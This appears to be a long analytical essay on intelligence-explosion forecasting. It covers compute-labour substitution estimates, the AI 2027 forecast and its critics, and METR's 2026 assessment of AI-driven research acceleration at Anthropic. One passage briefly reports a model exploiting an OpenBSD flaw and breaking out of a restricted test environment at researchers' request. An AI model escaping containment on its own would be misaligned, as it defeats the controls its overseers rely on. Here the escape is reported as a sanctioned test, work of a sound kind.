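Even with exact figures for software progress, much of the forecast would depend on which equation modellers chose. The calculations with r assume that research effort doubles whenever the number of AI researchers doubles. But researchers also need chips to run experiments, and in a software-only explosion the number of researchers would multiply while the stock of chips stayed the same.

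Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. A company trying to keep its costs down will then use twice as much compute per researcher if σ is 1, and four times as much if σ is 2. If σ is 0, it won't change the mix, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

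Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs with a standard formula:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is the number of researchers and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows how research effort changes from a starting value of 1 when a company adds researchers but no chips, with equal weight on the two inputs.

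| σ | Twice the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | no ceiling |

If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 2 in this example. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can run away only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think that condition is implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then produce an explosion without AI.

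### The same spending, two conclusions

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If the companies were keeping their costs down, it should be possible to estimate σ from how they changed their mix of staff and chips.

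In the first version of the model, σ came out at 2.58. Each time the price of compute halved relative to wages, compute per employee rose about sixfold, so spending on compute tripled relative to spending on wages. By this measure, companies could easily replace people with chips, and the formula implies that they could also replace chips with people.

The second version counts experiments instead of chips. Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, because a test on a small model may be a poor guide to a large one. Suppose those runs also grew sixfold while the price of compute halved. With six times the compute, a company could then run only as many experiments per employee as before, and each would cost three times as much relative to wages. If the company pays triple and doesn't run fewer experiments, it evidently has no good substitute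 for them. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A software-only explosion is possible under the first result but not under the second. Because the number of chips is fixed in such an explosion, neither the size of the largest training runs nor the number of experiments would grow. If σ is zero, adding AI researchers would achieve nothing, however many were added.

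Neither estimate is strong, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the second version, because it makes the number of experiments constant by definition. It also makes research compute change in proportion to training compute, which helps to explain why the second version accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, in which OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. Both estimates could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time, though an error of the same factor every year would not affect them.

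The first version's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, σ fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but under their own conditions an elasticity of 0.89 would prevent the explosion.

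But it would not block a fast takeoff. With equal weights, the ceiling on research effort would be more than 300 times the starting level, and a thousandfold increase in researchers would raise effort about 16-fold. If the elasticity were ½ instead, research effort could never more than double. Whether σ is above or below 1 determines whether the equation can reach infinity, but how far σ is below 1 matters more for how fast AI would improve.

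Whitfill and Wu offer one statistical argument for the second version. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if compute is the right thing to count. But the assumed ratio of one-third could produce much of that change by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure how much progress each team makes. Using AI labour instead of human labour would make the experiment cheaper. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

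The survey would probably not settle the value of σ. In the table, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by 33 per cent if σ is ½ and by 46 per cent if σ is 2, and few managers could judge such a small difference. With a hundred times as many researchers, the results differ about fifteenfold. A company can't hire that many people for a test, but it could run one by putting a hundred times as many AI agents on a problem while keeping their budget for experiments fixed.

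### Gains that grow with scale

Another way to choose between the two versions is to check whether small experiments have reliably predicted results in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier estimate that the efficiency of training language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. It tested well-known improvements on small models, adding or removing one at a time and then several together. Combined, the tested improvements, including the transformer, made training only about eight times as efficient.

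Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks they replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending the two curves to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 gives the transformer an advantage of about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. By contrast, the small changes researchers had made to the transformer since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size.

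These results also matter for estimates of r, which rely on measured software progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger models with the same design, a transformer made about twice as efficient by splitting it into specialised parts. The models' efficiency appears to rise by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, which would mean no progress. If much of the measured progress came from using existing ideas at larger scales, it would slow down once compute stopped growing, as a software-only explosion assumes it has. Estimates of r based on years when compute was growing could then be too high.

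The findings give mixed support to the claim that experiments must be large. A single small experiment would have greatly underestimated the transformer's advantage, but it would still have picked the right design. Gundlach and colleagues could also see that the advantage grew with scale by comparing models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The rule for dividing compute supports the claim better. An earlier version, based partly on models that were too small, led people who followed it to spend too little of their compute on data. Chan and colleagues regard the need for large experiments as an open question, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might learn to do it better.

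The 350-fold figure is a long extrapolation from small models, and it depends heavily on how well the LSTM would have scaled. Gundlach and colleagues found little research on LSTM scaling, and better LSTM settings might have narrowed the gap. They also didn't test data selection, reinforcement learning or anything introduced after 2023.

### When people still do some of the work

The calculations with r usually assume that AI already does all the research. If people still have to do a tenth of it, and the work needs every task in fixed proportions, research can go at most ten times as fast, however many AI researchers there are. This limit is permanent only if people's share of the work never shrinks. If the share halves every year, the limit rises from 10 to 20, 40 and then 80 times the original speed.

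Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, show that bottlenecks of this kind don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Their model also includes sources of growth that a software-only model leaves out. Progress in one area of research helps others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5 per cent of other research makes the equation go to infinity within six years.

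"Quickly enough" means the ceiling has to rise faster than ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate whether it does. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to software. Tadepalli infers from the range of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still have to do.

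On these figures, each doubling of total research effort raises the ceiling by 3.45 doublings, and anything above one is enough. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate assumes that more work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage of work on another. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, the same central figures give about 1.35, which is still enough but leaves little margin.

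The estimate treats longer tasks as harder, so it assumes that an AI that can do every ten-hour task can also do every one-hour task. But an experienced researcher may need only a minute to see that a promising result is a mistake, and AI may not learn to do this before it can complete a month-long programming project. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. Tadepalli also leaves out compute for experiments, so a high score doesn't mean that the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu tried to measure is gone.

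### The time a loop takes

Most of these equations put no upper limit on the rate of progress, so adding enough researchers can make it arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find, install and test improvements, and some of those steps must wait for others. AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating one another's work.

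Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. This limit rises as tools for dividing and coordinating work improve. If the tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual forecast stands. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer or turns into ordinary exponential growth at a higher rate. The limit is hard to estimate from past data because, Trammell thinks, a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. One test would be to give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed time.

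Ord also considers the feedback loop's generation time, which is the time from an improvement in AI to the next improvement it makes possible. In the continuous equation, this time is zero because every gain instantly speeds up the search for the next one.

Take the equation with an exponent p of 2, and let A start at 1:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^2 \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

With time in years, A reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months, and infinity after exactly one year. Now suppose that the improvements arrive once a year, and each arrival adds the square of the current value:

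$$A_{n+1} = A_n + A_n^2$$

| Years | Continuous equation | One-year loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 2 |
| 2 | – | 6 |
| 3 | – | 42 |
| 4 | – | 1,806 |
| 5 | – | 3,263,442 |

The yearly version never reaches infinity, however large the gains, because by any given date the loop has run a finite number of times and added a finite amount each time. But A still grows much faster than an exponential, which would multiply it by the same factor every year. Here the yearly factors are 2, 3, 7, 43 and 1,807.

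A can reach infinity at a finite date only if the trips around the loop get shorter quickly enough. If the first trip takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many trips fit into two years. A then reaches infinity even if each trip adds only 1, as in Solomonoff's loop of ever-faster chip researchers. If the trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, and A stays finite at every date no matter how much each trip adds.

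(The exponent p, which equals 1 + λ − β under full automation, is easy to confuse with r. Chan and colleagues' figures put both at 1.39, but only because their β is almost exactly 1. A λ of 0.70 and a β of about 0.5 give the same r and a p of 1.2.)

Ord thinks generation times can fall a lot but probably not to zero. Some improvement loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the instructions it works under, but these cover only a small part of what makes AI better. Training a new model takes months, and inventing a new way to manufacture chips takes decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth speeds up while the loops get shorter, continues as a very fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

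Physicists often treat an infinity in a model as a sign that the model has stopped applying because something it leaves out has become important. The continuous equation in the example leaves out the time a loop takes. This makes little difference while each doubling takes much longer than the loop. But the doublings keep getting shorter, so they eventually take less time than a loop of any fixed length. From then on, the equation predicts improvements before there has been time to make them.

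Some infinities are harmless because they come from the choice of measure. If an AI that makes one mistake in every thousand tasks improves until it makes none, the average number of tasks between mistakes goes to infinity, but its reliability rises only from 99.9 to 100 per cent. Ord warns that METR's time horizon could behave similarly. An infinite time horizon would mean that an AI could reliably do the kind of tasks METR tests, not that it was infinitely intelligent.

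### How much the loop delays a fast takeoff

Chan and colleagues use the continuous equation to forecast nine doublings in 17 months. Each doubling from the third on takes less than three months, but they note that a training run can take three months or more. If the automated researchers find improvements continuously but receive better software for their own work only every three months, the nine doublings take about 27 months instead of 17, with the same λ, β and starting speed. If they receive it every six months, the doublings take about three years. The continuous equation reaches infinity after about 19 months, when software in the three-month version is only about 25 times as good as at the start.

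Removing the infinity therefore delays the predicted growth, but the growth is still fast. In the three-month version, software improves about fivefold in the first year, twentyfold in the second, and faster after that. Some improvements could also reach the researchers sooner, since a company can refine an existing model without training a new one. A constant tenfold speed-up would be enough for a fast takeoff, so growth doesn't need to accelerate indefinitely.

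The critics are right that the choice of equation can decide the answer, but some choices matter much more than others. Adding a three-month loop removes the infinity but adds only ten months to the forecast, while counting experiments instead of chips can stop the explosion altogether. A general objection to simple models does not distinguish these cases. Ord, and Whitfill and Wu, found the difference by comparing one model with another, and in doing so identified quantities that companies could measure.

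Ord suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models and the reinforcement learning that follows. Those figures would show how soon the continuous equation stops being a good approximation, but they couldn't prove that an explosion was under way. If an AI's abilities grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but many equations would fit those three months, and only some of them ever reach infinity.

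## The AI 2027 forecast and its critics

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most widely read forecast of a fast takeoff, relied partly on a curve that reaches infinity. It tells the story of a fictional AI company called OpenBrain, in which AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. By March 2027, OpenBrain has an agent that codes better than its best engineers. AI then takes over more and more of the research, passes the human level in the middle of the year, and is superintelligent by about the start of 2028.

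Despite the title *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues each thought AI would more likely than not match people at most work after 2027, though they considered 2027 the most likely single year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the writers, explains that the story's dates followed the median forecast of Kokotajlo, the lead author, when they began writing. By publication, his median had moved to 2028. They had also nearly finished the text before METR released the data that one of their supporting models used, so that model was largely an argument for dates they had already chosen.

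### Measured horizons and judged multipliers

METR's researchers measured time horizons by timing skilled people on a set of software tasks and then giving the same tasks to AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they found that the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly an hour. At the stricter 80 per cent rate, which the AI 2027 forecasters used, it was only about 15 minutes.

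AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Its first method extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough. Its second starts from the date when AI should reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and adds time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work, such as handling large bodies of code.

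The second method's results depend heavily on who supplies the numbers. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project, lists a median date of 2027 with Nikola Jurkovic's estimates, 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with FutureSearch's own. Lifland then moved his overall forecast to 2030 to allow for things the model left out. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at listing such gaps and tend to discover new ones once AI has closed the old ones. One of the forecasters replied that nobody had thought earlier benchmarks were this close to the real job, but agreed that the history was a reason for caution.

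The forecasters estimated how long people alone would need to reach each milestone after the superhuman coder, then divided that time by how much AI would be speeding up the work. Their central multipliers were 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for an AI that matches the best human researchers at everything, 250 for one far better than those researchers, and 2,000 for general superintelligence. At a multiplier of 25, ten years of human research would take less than five months.

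Only the horizons and benchmark scores were measurements. The forecasters had to use judgment to estimate how the trend would curve, the horizon a superhuman coder needs, the size of the gaps, and all four multipliers, because none of those systems existed.

### A curve that barely needs a starting point

The most thorough criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal reviewed the forecast's code, which is only about 300 lines long, and objected mainly to how the first method extends METR's trend.

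The forecasters thought doublings were about as likely to keep getting shorter as to stay the same length. In the accelerating version, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, which corresponds to a p of about 1.15 in the simplest growth equation. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the pace the forecasters assumed, all the doublings together take 45 months, because the infinite series 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + ... sums to 45. Counting from March 2025, the horizon therefore reaches infinity in December 2028, whatever its initial length.

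The table shows how many months an AI would need to reach tasks that take a person a month, from different starting points.

| Horizon in March 2025 | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (the real figure) | 42 | 28 |
| 1 second | 86 | 39 |
| 1 nanosecond | 221 | 45 |

On the accelerating curve, even an AI with a time horizon of a nanosecond, which can't do anything at all, becomes able to complete month-long projects in less than four years. If the forecast hardly changes when the measured horizon is wrong by a factor of a trillion, the measurement provides little evidence for it.

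The infinite time horizon is easier to defend because, as Ord pointed out, it needn't mean infinite intelligence. A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so an AI might at some point become able to do tasks of any length. That is a reason to expect doublings to get shorter at some stage, but it isn't evidence that the shortening had begun by 2025 or that 10 per cent is the right amount.

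titotal also found that the curve fitted METR's earlier data poorly. Run backwards from March 2025, it gives about nine doublings since early 2019, where METR's trend gives a little over ten. That alone is a small miss. But the model also assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which makes its version of the past slower still. The same assumption means that even the supposedly steady version of the forecast accelerates.

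In response to the criticism, the forecasters apologised for a graph they had shared on social media, which did not show a typical run of their model. They dropped one of their arguments for shorter doublings, that companies' internal systems were ahead of the public ones, and agreed that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the second method. Lifland released a corrected model, and AI Futures Project reports that the changes lengthened his timelines noticeably but not greatly. He still considered it the least bad model available and asked which one titotal would use instead. titotal answered that nobody should base decisions on a model unless it has either a strong conceptual justification or a good match to existing data.

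Others were more forgiving. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, accepts that the accelerating curve was unjustified but defends using imperfect models when people have to make decisions anyway. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That may be true of the fit to 2019, but it doesn't address the problem shown in the table above, which concerns the future part of the curve.

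### The model that replaced it

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 models had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to help less before that point.

The new model was far more detailed, but its result still depended on a guess about whether doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. A METR researcher counted 33 parameters in the model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing only the parameter for this guess could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The researcher's own model had eight parameters and predicted 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032.

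By August 2026 the forecasters agreed that this was a serious weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they wrote that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred to extrapolate uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals.

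Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift at full automation at 20. The excess over 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so full automation arrives in about May 2028. With his lower bound for present uplift, 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030. With the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, it gives autumn 2027. The range is two and a half years, compared with 21 years for the single parameter in the older version. This is an improvement, although engineers' opinions of their own productivity are less reliable data than timed tasks.

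The forecasters added a third method based on AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date. This agreement provides less support than three independent methods would, because each relies on the same projection of computing power and software progress, and the forecasters admit they may have chosen parameters that suited what they already believed. They also added training time to the takeoff part of the model, which had let software improvements take effect without first training a new system. This correction made very fast takeoffs less likely.

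### What came early, on time and late

Time horizons have grown faster than METR's old trend. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, reached a time horizon of four hours on METR's chart at an 80 per cent success rate.

Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, the old trend of doubling every seven months would have given about 50 minutes a year later. Doubling every 4.5 months would have given about 1.6 hours, and the accelerating curve that titotal criticized would have given just under two hours. The model exceeded all three figures, so the forecasters were right to expect faster progress than the long-run trend. But we can't tell from this result which version of their forecast was better, because the two were still close together and both were too low.

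*METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but Zvi reports that benchmark trends have sped up. Naam also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can now complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long.

All of these comparisons are rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an uncertainty range for one model of 5 to 66 hours, nearly four doublings wide. METR has also changed its tasks, although *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the long-run doubling time stayed at seven months after one such change. The title of a November 2026 METR report describes the abilities most relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

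Critics also question what the tasks represent. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that they are unrealistic because a computer can score them all, none requires working with other people, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since 2024 on several measures, but warns that it may be confined to work such as programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Naam uses AI companies' internal data to argue that the AI 2027 scenario overstates by more than a hundredfold the length of real research tasks AI can do.

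The scenario's other predictions can be checked more directly.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results for August 2025 | Arrived in September | Weeks late |
| Agents that disappoint consumers but help programmers, 2025 | Happened much as described | On time |
| AI automates a lot of coding, early 2026 | Happened | On time |
| AI nearly as good as the best human hackers, early 2027 | Arguably reached by spring 2026 | Early |
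| AI completes tasks lasting months, late 2026 | 30 to 40 hours, by Todd's estimate | Late |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind, mid-2026 | Four months on one index, probably more in practice | About right |
| China merges its main AI projects, mid-2026 | No sign of it | Late or wrong |
| Leading company secure against insiders and crime syndicates, 2026 | Not achieved | Late |
| AI becomes a major public concern | No change in the survey the forecasters had chosen | Late |

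The forecasters call the last of these their biggest error, though they think they chose a poor survey, since people plainly talk about AI more than they used to. On hacking, FutureSearch describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited a flaw that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The model also broke out of a restricted test environment after researchers told it to try.

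The forecasters' overall grade for the scenario has changed over time. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 they put real progress at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. In August they raised their estimate to 70 to 90 per cent. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Zvi quotes Kokotajlo and Lifland as saying that, if METR is right, this acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect an AI that can do all of AI research to arrive in 2027.

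In November 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated a change in Kokotajlo's timelines as settling the matter. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that human-level AI was not coming in 2027 and that even Kokotajlo now doubted it would come this decade. Marcus was right that such a detailed story was very unlikely to come true in full, as Lifland also says. But within a few months Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 back to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

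### AI as a normal technology

The main rival forecast, the essay "AI as Normal Technology", appeared in the same month as *AI 2027*. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because they first had to redesign their factories and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate processes. They expect product development and adoption to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and the full economic effects to take decades.

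World output has not accelerated so far, as they expected. Observer reports that shopping through AI agents has struggled to catch on. It describes poor results from a checkout service that OpenAI tested with Walmart, but says Walmart's own in-app assistant has done well. Observer also judges that if all AI progress stopped today, institutions would need more than a decade to absorb what companies have already released.

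This doesn't count heavily against *AI 2027*, which also predicts that most of the economy will have changed little by late 2026. In a joint essay in late 2025, members of both teams agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could match people at nearly everything, but not after that. They disagreed about whether that point was near.

The evidence that distinguishes the two views is therefore about AI research, where the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise are weakest. An AI company needs no regulator's approval to use its own coding agent, and it has a strong incentive to redesign its work around one. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is correct, adoption there has been quick and has had a large effect, as *AI 2027* predicted. But if Naam is right that AI can reliably do only short tasks inside these companies, the "normal technology" view is more plausible than the time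 horizons suggest.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a less risky forecast, since a prediction that effects will take decades could hardly have failed within twenty months. *AI 2027* could have failed badly in almost any quarter, so it should get more credit for its correct predictions, even though it also has more misses.

### Skill and luck

In 2021 Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of AI's near future that proved roughly right. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that most of it held up, despite errors such as predicting a flood of AI propaganda that never arrived and expecting American chip controls two years later than they came. The post also says the AI 2027 team has "no illusions" about being as lucky again.

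A simpler method would probably have predicted 2025 as well as *AI 2027* did, so the forecast's accuracy that year is weak evidence of skill. As Scott Alexander observed in a check-in on *AI 2027*, the early predictions mostly extended benchmark trends, while the later ones depend on a disputed theory of self-improvement, so accuracy on the early ones is little evidence for the later ones. *AI 2027* did predict time horizons better than the seven-month doubling trend, but so would anyone who had extended only the most recent year of METR's data, which already showed faster doublings.

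Another test is whether things happened for the reasons the forecaster gave, and here the evidence is mixed. The scenario's central claim is that AI will speed up AI research well before it can do all of it, and METR's November estimate supports this. But the forecasters' own models did not lead them to expect the speed-up so soon. According to Zvi, Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this one only about a 4 per cent chance. If a superhuman coder does arrive in 2027, the scenario will have been right about the date, but the models built to justify and then correct that date did not predict how it would come about.

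Lifland's forecasts show how hard it is to grade a judgement before the outcome is known. In the AI 2027 period, his model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he distrusted it and said 2030 instead. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more right. Three months later he expected an AI better than a superhuman coder in 2027. If he is right, the model's date was too late and his correction made it less accurate.

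A forecast can be roughly right even when its model is poorly grounded, because the forecaster may know things that the model leaves out. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and thought about the subject for years, and he reached his dates before he had a model. But other people can't inspect that kind of knowledge, so they can trust it only as far as it keeps producing good predictions. Two long forecasts are too few to establish such a record, particularly when the most important part of the second can't be checked yet.

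A disagreement about a dated prediction is more useful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leaves AI more capable than any human expert at more than 50 per cent. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects full automation around 2040, puts it at about 20 per cent. If it happens, the result will favour Kokotajlo's view by at least 2.5 to one, and if it doesn't, the result will favour Erdil's by at least 1.6 to one.

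## Measured acceleration inside AI companies in 2026

The AI 2027 forecasters had to guess how much AI was speeding up AI research, because the companies that could measure it kept most of their records private. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined some of those records at Anthropic. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

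*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed roughly 15 employees and reviewed data on training compute, staffing and model performance, including test scores for three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, the company had therefore made progress that would have taken almost two years at its earlier pace.

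METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica reports that METR's benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR also says it could have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. If that earlier pace was about a quarter below normal, a true speed-up of 1.4 would look like 1.9.

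People outside the company could hardly have seen the change. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 when it released a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR got a higher figure because it added three newer, unreleased models to the data. The higher figure might mean the pace was still rising, but three more models are too few to tell.

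### Why METR credits AI

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, because Anthropic's compute was still growing at the same rate as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. At the low end of METR's range, the same share makes progress 1.24 times as fast.

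The public argument for the 80 per cent is fairly weak. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that a hiring spree, a new store of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't have kept it going for so long. But Epoch AI has described a breakthrough that seems to have sustained an acceleration. It found that two straight lines fit progress since 2023 best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. They first appeared during METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone doesn't explain a change a year later, but another such breakthrough could.

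METR may have much better evidence, but readers can't see it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the 80 per cent figure as the opinion of a well-informed group rather than a result others can reproduce.

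METR also depends on Anthropic for access, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. METR still contradicted it, saying that the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

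The index also consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Revenue is a rough check that doesn't depend on tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. However, Todd warns that Anthropic was taking market share from OpenAI, so its revenue grew faster than the industry's.

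### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect than METR did. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had estimated about six times with Claude Mythos 5.

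A company can have employees who work 12 times as fast and still make progress only about twice as fast. Suppose a project to improve a model used to take 20 weeks. Researchers spent ten of them writing code and analysing results, and the other ten waiting for training runs, chips and decisions. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times as fast, those ten weeks shrink to about six days and the whole project takes 10.8 weeks, which is 1.85 times as fast. A sixfold gain would already make the project 1.7 times as fast, so going from sixfold to 12-fold shortens it by only 7 per cent. However fast the coding and analysis become, the ten weeks of waiting remain, so the project can't become more than twice as fast.

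The even split between working and waiting is an assumption, and a sensible company would move people and chips to whatever was holding up the work. But the example shows that the polls and METR's estimate don't contradict each other, and that the company's speed depends more on how much waiting AI can remove than on whether the true personal gain is 8 or 12.

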